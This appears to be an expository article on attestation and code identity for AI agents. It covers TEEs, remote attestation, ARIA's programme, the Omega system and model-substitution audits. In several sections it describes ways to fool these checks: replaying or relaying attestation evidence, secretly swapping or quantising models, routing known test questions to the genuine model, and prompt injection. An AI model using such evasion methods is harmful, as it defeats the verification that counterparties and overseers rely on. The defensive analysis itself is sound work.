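# Attested code identity as a basis for trust between AI agents of different organisations

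## The problem of trusting an unknown agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as placing orders or calling tools, for a person or an organisation. When the agents of two organisations deal with each other, each side has to decide how far to rely on a program that somebody else wrote and runs. Attested code identity is one proposed basis for that decision. The agent supplies a cryptographic proof of exactly which code and settings it is running, and the other side uses the proof to judge what the agent is likely to do. The underlying technique has existed in computer security for about two decades, but its use between AI agents is recent and still mostly limited to research prototypes.

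Suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps needs a valve housing made to its own drawings. Its purchasing agent finds a supplier whose sales agent quotes a good price. Before confirming the order, the sales agent asks for the full, confidential specifications and a £40,000 deposit. The two companies have never traded with each other. The supplier is the sales agent's *operator*, the organisation that runs it and answers for it. The manufacturer is the *counterparty*, which must decide whether to trust the sales agent.

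How sure the manufacturer needs to be depends on how much it could lose. In an example with invented figures, a successful order would save it £10,000, and bad conduct would lose it the £40,000 deposit. If only the deposit is at stake, paying is worthwhile on average when the probability *p* of proper conduct satisfies *p* × 10,000 > (1 − *p*) × 40,000, or *p* above 80%. If bad conduct would also mean a leak of the drawings to a competitor, at a further cost of £150,000, the threshold rises to 95%. The manufacturer would discover a missing deposit within weeks, but it may never be able to trace a leaked drawing to anyone.

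Companies already have ways to gain that sort of confidence in strangers. A supplier with many satisfied customers has a reputation to lose. A contract lets the manufacturer sue for the deposit, though a lawsuit abroad can cost more than £40,000 and a court can't reverse the leak of a drawing to a competitor. Auditors and certification bodies inspect a supplier on behalf of many buyers at once. In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, Kleppmann (2026) describes almost the same case, a manufacturer's agent looking for a component supplier with no prior history, and finds existing ways of vetting, such as flying someone over to inspect the factory, expensive and slow. Such a visit makes little sense for an agent that compares forty suppliers in a minute.

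Unlike a human sales representative, a software agent is a program stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can compute its fingerprint, check whether it matches the file that an auditor examined last month, and in principle read the program or run a copy on test cases. However, the supplier may treat its agent's code as a trade secret, in which case the manufacturer sees only the fingerprint and depends on somebody else's reading of the code. Also, the model that makes an AI agent's decisions consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads a pricing script.

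Even complete knowledge of the sales agent would not tell a buyer how well the factory works, and the housings could arrive cracked even if the agent behaved scrupulously. Kleppmann's own project aims to address that problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A supplier could use them to show that its goods went through a claimed process while keeping its commercial data private. Code attestation concerns only the software that handles the drawings and negotiates over the deposit.

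### From a hash to remote attestation

A cryptographic *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the supplier edits its agent's instructions from "delete drawings after quoting" to "keep drawings after quoting", the hash changes.

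A *measurement* is a hash of code or configuration, taken when a machine loads it. *Configuration* means everything besides the program code that the operator sets before the agent acts. An agent's *code identity* is the measurement, or set of measurements, that identifies exactly which code and configuration the agent runs.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The supplier's agent signs its quotation with the private key, and the purchasing agent uses the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the quotation and that nobody has altered it since. A validly signed quotation can still contain false promises.

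A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an authority that the manufacturer already accepts, that a given public key belongs to a given company or machine. A certificate for the supplier's key does not show what software the supplier is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model on infrastructure that somebody has tampered with.

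A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner, who normally controls everything on the machine, cannot read or alter its contents. If the supplier runs its sales agent inside a TEE, the supplier's own administrators should be unable to copy the manufacturer's drawings from memory or patch the program while it runs.

In *remote attestation*, the supplier's processor measures what it loads into the TEE and signs the measurements to produce *evidence*. The purchasing agent traces the signature back to a *root of trust*, a key it accepts without further proof, such as the chip maker's signing key. It then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the measurements of an approved build. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the verifier obtains proof, without physical access to the machine, that an agent is running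 specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment.

Some schemes also tie the evidence to a particular exchange. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a signed document that includes a hash of the input and the output, so a verifier can tell which program produced which answer. This requires the program's code to be public. With such a document, the manufacturer could establish that a known program produced yesterday's quotation, but it would still have to work out for itself what the program will do with the drawings next week.

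### Origins in trusted computing

The idea comes from trusted computing, a hardware industry effort of the early 2000s. A consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, wrote the specifications. The central component was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip with a private key that never leaves it, which can attest to a remote party which software a computer has started. One early motive was copy protection. A record company, for example, could release a song only to machines that proved they were running an unmodified player. Critics objected that such a computer is secured against its own owner. The free-software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing", and the cryptographer Ross Anderson warned of the power that whoever controlled the infrastructure would have. Some opponents asked for an "owner override", which would let a person physically present at the machine make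 it attest to software of his choosing. Members of the consortium refused, and supporters of the technology argued that an override would let any owner forge an attestation. The purchasing agent needs attestations that the owner cannot forge, because the supplier owns the server. Later hardware changed the unit of protection, first to isolated parts of a single application, as in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and then to entire virtual machines, which have room for an agent and its model weights.

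### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has a programme devoted to dealings between agents that have no prior reason to trust each other. ARIA published version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), on 10 February 2026. The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), issued the same day, gives the programme's budget as £49.8m.

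The argument for the spending is economic. Finding a partner, negotiating an agreement and enforcing it all cost money (economists call these transaction costs), and agents could do much of this work cheaply if they could verify one another. They could also strike bargains too small to be worth a contract today. ARIA's example is a delivery van whose agent pays residents' agents a few pence for the pollution the van brings into their street. The argument is also political. Today, two agents that want to trade would probably both go through a shared platform that controls identity, rules and fees, and ARIA would rather they verified each other directly.

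The thesis lists several capabilities that agents have and people lack, and three of them bear on the pump maker's decision. *Black-box access* means seeing how another agent responds to inputs without seeing its code. The purchasing agent could send the supplier's agent a hundred trial enquiries. With *white-box access*, it could also see the code and simulate the supplier's agent before dealing with it. A *credible commitment* verifiably binds an agent to a future course of action, often using cryptography or secure hardware.

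Attestation supports all these capabilities because it can link the build that the manufacturer tested or read to the build now requesting £40,000. A hundred good answers from a trial version are weak evidence if the supplier can switch to another version for the real order. Work on program equilibrium also starts by assuming white-box access. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, where neither author gains by submitting a different one. ARIA removed AI game theory as a core pillar of its research in version 2.0, though its theory track still includes research on when commitments and simulation provably widen the range of outcomes agents can reach.

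A commitment can reduce how much the manufacturer has to predict. An earlier version of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, from November 2025, sketches a negotiation in which two agents share private data through hardware that guarantees its erasure if the deal falls through. This would be close to ideal for protecting the drawings during the negotiation. Once the order goes ahead, people and machines in the factory need access to the drawings, and the hardware can no longer guarantee their erasure. The deposit is even harder to protect because the money moves through bank accounts outside the hardware.

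ARIA recommends secure hardware only for exchanges of little economic value, or as one layer of defence among several. In its view, the hardware is practical today but gives weaker guarantees than programmable cryptography, a family of techniques for computing on encrypted data and for proving that a computation was correct. Those techniques are still impractical for many applications. By ARIA's standard, the pump maker should want more than an attestation before it hands over its drawings and £40,000.

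ARIA's programme separates coordination between agents from alignment, by which it means keeping an agent in step with its user's preferences, and it expects to make progress on coordination even with "misaligned" agents. This seems right where a mechanism limits what the other agent can do, as with guaranteed erasure. It is less convincing where the counterparty has to predict what an agent will freely choose to do, because the prediction depends on the agent's dispositions, which the programme sets aside. Even alignment in ARIA's sense would not protect the manufacturer from losing a deposit to a sales agent that faithfully serves a dishonest supplier.

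The programme is at an early stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on TEE sandboxes for agents among the first group of projects, alongside Kleppmann's centre, which starts with a grant of £2.4m. ARIA is building an Arena, a physical site in the UK where agents will run small trading organisations while hostile teams earn rewards for finding weaknesses in them. The *Scaling Trust* programme page gives early 2027 as the opening date, somewhat later than the call for proposals had planned, so the Arena has not yet produced evidence on how well agents with these protections withstand determined fraud.

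### The five premises

If the manufacturer sends the drawings and the deposit in reliance on an attestation, it is using the fact that a certain build is now running on the supplier's server to predict what the agent will do later. It predicts that the agent will use the drawings only for this order, and will arrange the return of the deposit if the order falls through. This inference requires five premises.

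1. The measurement covers what determines the agent's actions. The supplier could leave the program code untouched and add a line to the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, telling it to forward every drawing to a sister company. A hash of the program alone would not change. Existing designs differ a good deal in their coverage. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the agent's code, its models, its policy and even the user's inputs, along with any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. The scheme in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* measures a public program containing a guardrail, a safety check on the agent, and the developer loads the agent itself afterwards.

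2. The evidence is genuine. The signing key must still be secret, the TEE must actually keep the supplier out, and the evidence must come from the machine that is running the sales agent now. Prototypes do not always put this to the test. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) presents a scheme for agents of different organisations that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions. Its simulation makes these comparisons inside a single process, with no signed reports, so its results have no bearing on whether a dishonest operator could forge them.

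3. The counterparty knows how such an agent tends to act. A hash is an arbitrary string, and it helps the manufacturer only if somebody has connected that build with a body of experience, such as an audit, a set of tests or a long run of earlier orders. A flawless attestation of a build that nobody has ever examined gives it very little to go on.

4. The agent stays as measured. Weeks may pass between the check and the day on which the deposit falls due for return, and in that time the supplier can install an update or restart the server with a different build. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* runs its check once, when a request first enters the network, and does not repeat it for agents in other organisations that the request reaches later.

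5. The agent acts under new inputs as expected. An unchanged agent still reads new messages every day. One of them may contain a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows, or may simply describe a situation that no test covered. Security researchers were looking beyond code identity before AI agents came into the picture. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites a proposal by Haldar and colleagues to attest higher-level properties of a program in place of its code alone, and an argument by Kil and colleagues that attestation has to take in what happens while a system runs as well as its state at start-up. The paper's own system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it has authority to do. Observed actions, though, are past actions by the time anyone attests them, and the manufacturer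 has to decide about the drawings before the supplier's agent has done anything with them.

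## What a code identity names

An attestation covers only the files that somebody chose to measure, so the supplier's measurement may leave out something that determines its sales agent's actions. A reasonably complete list of what determines those actions has six entries, shown here with invented examples of changes that would matter to the manufacturer.

| Component | In the supplier's sales agent | A change that would matter |
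|---|---|---|
| Program | Code that receives enquiries, calls the model and sends replies | A new line copies each drawing to a second server |
| Model weights | The language model that writes replies and chooses actions | A cheaper model mixes up two customers' files |
| Adapter | Extra weights trained on the supplier's past quotations | Retraining on sales talks that pushed for large deposits |
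| System prompt | Standing instructions, including "delete drawings after quoting" | "Delete" becomes "keep" |
| Tool list | Functions the agent may call, such as a price database and email | The supplier adds a file-sharing tool |
| Policy | Rules, enforced outside the model, on what each tool may do | The rule limiting email to the customer's own address disappears |

Write H for the hash function and c₁ to cₙ for the components. The measurement of component i is mᵢ = H(cᵢ). The code identity is the list of names with their measurements or, where a single value is more convenient, the hash of that list:

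I = H(name₁ ‖ m₁ ‖ name₂ ‖ m₂ ‖ … ‖ nameₙ ‖ mₙ)

The sign ‖ means joining end to end. Two agents have the same code identity when every component on the list is the same, byte for byte. The list includes names because an entry reading "adapter: none" shows the manufacturer that the agent runs without an adapter, whereas with no adapter entry the manufacturer couldn't tell whether there is one.

From the single value, the manufacturer can learn only that something differs from the audited build. With the full list, it could see that the program and weights match and only the system prompt has changed. The supplier may still prefer the single value, because the list can reveal which model the supplier uses. Anyone can hash a publicly available weights file and compare the result with the list.

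The match has to be exact, so harmless edits count as much as harmful ones. Suppose a programmer at the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, a note for other programmers that the computer skips. The hash of the source file changes, and the audit of the old file no longer applies. Two hashes also give no hint of how far apart the files are, so the manufacturer can't distinguish the corrected comment from a new line that copies drawings. Someone has to examine the new version and publish a new reference value. For a supplier that updates its agent every week, this is a real expense. (Hashing the compiled program avoids this particular case, provided the compiler drops comments and otherwise produces the same output every time.)

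A short list has the opposite problem. If the supplier runs two sales agents on the same weights but tells one to delete drawings and the other to keep them, a hash of the weights is the same for both. *AI Identity* distinguishes model-level identity, which two deployments of the same weights share even if they behave differently, from agent-level identity, which includes the system prompt, tools and credentials. A claim to run an "attested model" is therefore much weaker than it sounds, since one word in the prompt could affect the safety of the drawings more than the choice between two good models.

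### Keys, certificates, names and fingerprints

Much of what companies currently call agent identity, most commonly a key or an account, does not identify the agent's code. An API key, for example, is a fixed string that a program uses to log in to a service. According to industry figures in *AI Identity*, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which do not even distinguish between two agents of the same company. A private signing key is better, but any program that holds it can use it. If the supplier replaces its audited agent and copies the key across, the new agent's logins and signatures will still pass verification.

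A certificate for the organisation has a similar gap. The supplier may hold a genuine certificate for its handling of customer files, from an auditor who inspected its procedures in March, but the sales agent now requesting the drawings may have gone into service in June.

Product and model names are weaker still, since the operator writes them. Asking the model directly doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA. The models usually claimed to be LLaMA, though occasionally one named its real developer. Even without such a prompt, the models could give only their family name and developer. They answered questions about their size or numerical precision reliably less than 5% of the time.

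In behavioural fingerprinting, a tester infers which model a service runs by comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found one reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" answered more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When they ran that open model themselves, it scored 42.93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics, it scored 3.33% against 14.44%. A buyer who tested the service only on science questions would probably have noticed no difference.

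A more basic problem for the manufacturer is that fingerprints are based on replies. A sales agent that secretly forwards drawings to a sister company can give exactly the same replies as one that deletes the drawings.

### Binding an Agent Card to a workload

Agents looking for each other online often start from an *Agent Card*, a structured file in which an operator publishes its agent's skills, capabilities and connection details. The card is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, Google published the protocol in April 2025. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the card to a business card, on which anyone can print "doctor". Red Hat's engineers are working on a remedy in Kagenti, software that manages agents on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines.

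Kagenti ties each card to a *workload*, a program running in the cluster. The identity service SPIRE gives the workload a short certificate containing its namespace (a named section of the cluster) and its service account. When the agent starts, a helper program signs the card with the matching private key. Changing even one character of the card after that invalidates the signature. Kagenti then checks the certificate and compares the name in it with the one it expects for that card. If the names differ, Kagenti either logs a warning or marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the workload's network traffic.

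This stops an impostor elsewhere in the cluster from publishing a convincing copy of the sales agent's card. But a namespace and a service account identify a place in the supplier's cluster, and the supplier decides what runs there. The supplier can deploy a different agent there, with the same card, and pass every check. *AI Identity* describes this as a general limit of workload identity, which authenticates the container but not its content.

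Red Hat acknowledges a related weakness. An attacker who has compromised the supplier's build process could put an altered card into the legitimate workload, and the binding would still hold. The engineers are exploring a further signature, made when the card is built, to show that it came from a trusted process. That signature would not prove that the card describes the workload accurately. The card's author could add hashes of the program and weights, but the manufacturer would have to trust the supplier for those hashes until some hardware signed them. The certificates would also normally lead back to an authority that the supplier runs. Kagenti's approach seems most useful inside one company, and Red Hat says it is still in development and does not promise a supported product.

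### Omega's combined identity

The supplier may have written the prompt and the policy for its agent, while one firm trained the model, another made the adapter, and a cloud company owns the machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, published in December 2025 by a group mostly at the Technical University of Munich, describes Omega, a system that combines its measurements of such components into one attested identity. Omega runs many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine (a whole virtual machine in a TEE), together with a graphics processor that offers similar protection.

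In Omega, the measurements build up in layers. Before the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform that will host the agents. Omega measures both and compares them with reference values inside the monitor, and start-up continues only if they match. The platform also checks an attestation from the graphics processor and includes a hash of it in the virtual machine's signed report.

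When somebody first uses an agent, Omega fetches the agent's program, model, adapters and policy from a registry, measures each one and keeps the measurements in protected memory. At the end of a task, it measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and issues a report that combines these new measurements with the stored ones. The designers call this *differential attestation* because Omega measures only what is new for each report.

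In the group's tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. If these steps run one after the other, attestation takes about 26 seconds for a first request and only the final 0.2 seconds for a later request to the same agent. If the supplier changes only its agent's program, attestation takes less than two extra seconds, because the much larger model file needs no new hash. Excluding measurement time, each turn of an agent's work took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in ordinary containers, both with an unprotected graphics processor. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine.

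These figures come from a prototype that lacks the hardware privilege levels meant to separate agents from the monitor and the platform. The group also ran its evaluation without the measured start-up. From a small separate test, it estimates that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to task time, so the speed results may well hold once they are added. A machine-checked proof supports the security of the full design. It shows that a user who successfully verifies a report can trust that a genuine Omega instance computed the result, but it covers only a model of the protocol and assumes that the hardware attestation works.

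Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which are leaks through timing and other indirect signals. It also assumes that a component, once validated, "behaves according to its attested measurement". That assumption is reasonable for someone designing an isolation system, but the manufacturer mainly wants to find out how a component with a given measurement behaves.

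It is less clear whether a code identity covers external tools. The group's security analysis lists attestation of tools as the defence against malicious ones, but its list of what differential attestation verifies, from the trusted monitor to the user's inputs, omits tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, likewise places outside services and storage beyond the attested boundary or only partly within it. The supplier's code identity may therefore establish that its agent can call an email tool without establishing what the email service does with an attached drawing.

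#### Private agents and growing memory

Omega measures agents even though it loads them long after the machine has started. Late loading is a problem only if the loading program does not measure the agent, as in the guardrail scheme. The manufacturer then learns only that the guardrail program is genuine, and the supplier could put any agent inside it.

A supplier can keep its agent secret and still have it measured. It can show the agent's files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and give the manufacturer only the hashes. If a component is short and has only a few plausible versions, as a tool list might, an outsider could identify it by hashing each version and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

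Memory is hard to include in a code identity. The sales agent keeps notes on its customers, and if those notes were a component, its code identity would change with every enquiry and no reference value could match it. Omega keeps long-term memory in a separate encrypted log, with a counter that exposes any attempt to restore an older version. This protects the notes against tampering by the cloud company, but the manufacturer still cannot tell what the agent has written in them.

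### A model behind an outside API

Many agents don't contain a model. Their program sends text to a model on another company's server through an API and acts on the text that comes back. The supplier's code identity then covers the server's address and the name of the requested model, but not the model's weights. If the company behind the API switches models, the agent's hash stays the same, and even an honest supplier might not know about the switch.

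Such switches appear to be common at least among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, each a model offered by one of three resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. The sample excluded official and openly documented channels, so these rates are weak evidence about suppliers that buy directly from a model's developer. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof.

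To test their tools, the researchers set up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. The fingerprinting method, LLMmap, wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. *Model equality testing*, which asks whether two sets of answers could come from the same source, had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% but missed 18.67% of substitutes. These rates may understate the tools' errors, since the researchers modelled the three substitutions on ones that fingerprinting had already detected in the market.

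Subtler changes are harder to detect. Providers often *quantise* a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. A provider can also hide the change by sending only some requests to the quantised model. When that model answered a fifth of the requests, equality testing flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. A provider can also watch for well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

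*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from the API with answers from a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. It reports better detection than earlier methods across quantisation, harmful retraining and complete substitution. But an auditor also has to allow for legitimate differences, because providers choose different sampling settings and add default system prompts, usually without saying so, and each choice shifts the text slightly.

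The newest text-only method starts from that problem. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run every answer through a copy of the claimed model and calculate how surprising it is. Let sₜ be the surprisal of the token (roughly, word) at position t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. Let Hₜ be the surprisal to expect at that position, and σₜ² its variance. The score of an answer is

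z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

An answer that the claimed model really wrote should score near zero. The scores depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so they pick the value at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero. This corrects for most differences between legitimate configurations, because they tend to shift all the scores together, but a substitute model still leaves individual answers with unusually high scores. The auditor flags the provider if too many answers still score above 3. For one set of short answers, the limit was 7 in 200, based on running the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

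Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Adapted versions of the rank-based test and of model equality testing detected none of the main substitutes under the same tolerance for honest variation. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that much of the older tests' power depended on knowing how the honest provider had set up its model.

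A close relative of the claimed model can still escape detection. On long answers, the audit never caught one deployment of the previous release of the same model more than 7% of the time, even when it handled a quarter of the requests. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5. System prompts can also cause false alarms. One provider that openly added its own system prompt to the claimed model set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Another, which served a different model, set it off in 0.4% and 52.5%. The supplier's sales agent always runs with a system prompt that the manufacturer cannot see. *API-TAIL* therefore suits the supplier, which calls the model directly, much better than the manufacturer, which sees only the agent's finished replies.

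If the provider cooperates, it can return log probabilities, which are the model's own probabilities for the words it chose. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can give, but the numbers vary somewhat between machines, and several large providers did not offer them in March 2025. In *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider returns a compressed copy of the model's internal state with each answer. A small network, trained only on the specified model's internal states, then uses this copy to predict a known fact about the prompt, such as which words it contained. If the prediction is correct, the provider probably ran the specified model.

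SVIP wrongly rejected the specified model in 3.49% of queries on average, accepted a smaller substitute in under 3%, and took less than 0.01 seconds per query. If errors on different queries are independent, using thirty queries reduces the rate of each kind of mistake to below one in 100,000. The full protocol includes a secret because, in a simpler version, an attacker could calculate a passing response without running any language model, and succeeded 99.9% of the time. The full protocol still requires open weights and a third party to train and run the check. Because the internal state comes from the model's reading of the prompt, it is evidence that the right model read the question, but a smaller model might still have written the answer. Mei and colleagues mention TOPLOC and DiFR among later schemes that depend on the provider's cooperation. Both are designed to tolerate the small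 numerical differences between machines running the specified model.

All these methods produce a statistical judgement about a batch of past answers. Zhang and colleagues note that an endpoint that passes in one measurement period may behave differently in the next. Alternatively, the model company could run its model in a TEE and attest the weights itself. In a test with a small Llama model on one graphics processor, Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, though the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. The supplier's agent could then check the model's evidence before each session and refuse to work with any other build. Because that check would be part of the agent's measured program, the manufacturer could rely on it without contacting the model company. The main obstacle is that the model company has to agree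 to provide the evidence.

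## How an agent proves its code identity in an exchange

Suppose an auditor has examined the supplier's sales agent and published its measurements. Anyone can copy them, so a supplier that wanted to cheat could run a different program and send the manufacturer the audited hashes. The second of the five premises, that the evidence is genuine, therefore depends on who signs the measurements and what else the signature covers.

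The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a common vocabulary for the parties involved, set out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The *attester*, in the example the supplier's server, produces evidence about itself. A *verifier* checks the evidence and issues a signed *attestation result*. The *relying party*, here the purchasing agent, uses the result to decide what to do. The verifier needs an *endorser*, usually the chip maker, to vouch that the hardware measures and signs properly, and a *reference value provider*, here the auditor, to supply the measurements of approved builds. One organisation can hold several of these roles, so the manufacturer could run its own verifier.

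The RATS document (RFC 9334) describes roles and messages but does not define a data format. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF standardised in 2025 as RFC 9711, provides one. An EAT is a signed list of claims with standard names. The claims can include the nonce, the hardware model, the software's measurements and whether debugging is on. Chip makers also have their own evidence formats. A verifier that can read them all can report to the purchasing agent in a single format, so the agent needs to recognise only the verifier's signature.

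### A mutual attestation step by step

Suppose each company runs its agent in a TEE on its own server, and the two agents connect for the first time. They could attest to each other as follows.

1. The agents open an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Each agent creates a pair of keys for this connection inside its TEE, and the private key never leaves it.

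2. Each agent sends the other a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.

3. The sales agent hashes the purchasing agent's nonce together with its own public channel key, and hands the result to its processor. The processor adds the measurements and a description of its own state, such as its firmware version, and signs everything. Write *m* for the measurements, *v* for the processor's state, *n* for the nonce, *K* for the channel key and *k* for the processor's signing key. The evidence is then

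   E = Signₖ(m, v, H(n ‖ K))

4. The purchasing agent passes the evidence to its verifier. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the processor's key up to the chip maker's root key, and checks that the maker hasn't revoked any of them. It recalculates H(n ‖ K), compares *m* with the auditor's reference values and rejects firmware with known flaws.

5. The verifier returns a signed result, for example that the March build of the sales agent is running on an up-to-date processor.

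6. The purchasing agent applies its own policy. It might release the drawings to any audited build but refer a deposit of more than £10,000 to a human buyer.

The supplier's agent makes the same checks in the other direction, perhaps to keep its price list from a competitor posing as a customer. One side has to show its evidence first, which carries some risk. Birkholz and colleagues point out that evidence describes a machine in detail, and an attacker who learns that its firmware is outdated can target an attack better. At least one side therefore needs evidence it can safely show a stranger.

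As in Omega, the measurements usually build up in layers. A malicious program in a lower layer could report any hash for the agent above it, so the verifier needs reference values for the firmware and the loader as well as the agent.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. The steps above follow the *background-check model*, in which the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to a verifier. In the *passport model*, the supplier obtains an attestation result in advance and shows it to each customer. Passports might suit a purchasing agent that compares forty suppliers in a minute, since it can check them even when the verifier is offline. However, a passport describes the agent as it was when the passport was issued, and the manufacturer has to accept a verifier that the supplier picked. With a background check, the verifier can see which companies are talking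 to each other and when, which a manufacturer planning a new pump might prefer to keep private.

### Replayed and relayed evidence

Each part of the evidence closes off a different way to cheat.

| Part of the evidence | What a dishonest supplier could do without it |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Run any program on a genuine processor |
| Nonce | Send old evidence from before it changed the agent |
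| Channel key | Pass on new evidence from a different machine |
| Firmware version | Use a processor with a flaw that the maker has since fixed |
| Debug setting | Turn on a testing mode that exposes the TEE's memory |
| Signature and certificates | Make up the whole report |

Suppose the supplier runs the audited build on Monday, saves the signed evidence, installs a different agent on Tuesday and replays the saved evidence on Wednesday. That evidence still has a valid signature and the right measurements, but it cannot contain the new nonce that the purchasing agent sends on Wednesday.

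A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose if the TEE had a trustworthy clock, but many TEEs can only read a clock outside their protection, which the supplier could set to any time. Alternatively, a third party can send everyone a new identifier at intervals, which the attester includes in its evidence. This suits a verifier that deals with thousands of agents, because it doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each.

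A nonce shows when the processor signed the evidence, which may be long after it took the measurements. For example, the processor could measure the agent when the server starts, store the result and sign it three weeks later. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that stored measurements are still accurate.

A supplier can defeat the nonce check by relaying evidence from another server. It runs the audited build on one server and a dishonest agent on another. When the purchasing agent sends its nonce to the dishonest agent, that agent forwards it to the audited server, receives new evidence and passes it back. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct, so the manufacturer sends its drawings to the dishonest agent.

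The channel key prevents this. The honest server's evidence contains that server's key, and the dishonest agent doesn't have the matching private key, so it cannot use the evidence for its connection with the manufacturer. The protection depends on the audited program keeping its private key secret. If the program had a function for exporting the key, the supplier could move the key to the dishonest agent, so the auditor would need to check for such a function. Passports need the same link to the channel, because an attestation result is also a file that somebody can forward.

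This mistake has occurred in practice. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, 2026) cites a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, as an example of what attackers can exploit when evidence is not linked to the connection. It also calls for a link to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gives each machine. This is meant to stop an attacker from diverting a connection to a machine that they control, which might run the same approved software.

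### The state of the standards

A certificate does not show what software a server is running, so an IETF working group called SEAT is working on combining attestation with TLS. Mihalcea's document contributes to this work. It is an individual draft from June 2026, so it has no formal standing as a standard, and it expires on 18 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. It describes what a protocol should achieve and leaves the protocol itself to other documents. Most of its use cases come from companies that plan to deploy the technology.

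One of its goals is to use attestation alongside ordinary certificates, without replacing them. This matters for the deposit because a chip maker's endorsement typically covers every processor of a given kind, whoever owns it. If the supplier's sales agent were a commercial product, a fraudster could buy the same product, run it unmodified on a genuine processor and pass attestation. The company certificate shows the manufacturer which company it is about to pay.

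Mihalcea also discusses AI agents directly, noting that an agent's configuration usually changes more often than the underlying platform. Mihalcea proposes that an agent should present new evidence over the existing connection before a consequential action such as a payment. The draft doesn't cover which builds a relying party should accept, so even with a finished protocol, the manufacturer would still have to write that policy.

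The IETF's remote attestation working group is also drafting a common wrapper for attestation messages in different formats and a fuller account of endorsements and reference values, according to an April 2026 copy of *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

Standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. *AI Identity* reviews AIMS, an individual submission to another IETF working group. AIMS would combine existing standards and manage an agent's credentials throughout its life, but it leaves important security questions open. Another individual draft, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), proposes an "agent passport", a credential in which an issuing authority vouches for an agent's key and assigns it one of five trust levels. This credential is broader than the attestation result in the RATS passport model, and a valid one doesn't necessarily mean that hardware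 has measured the agent.

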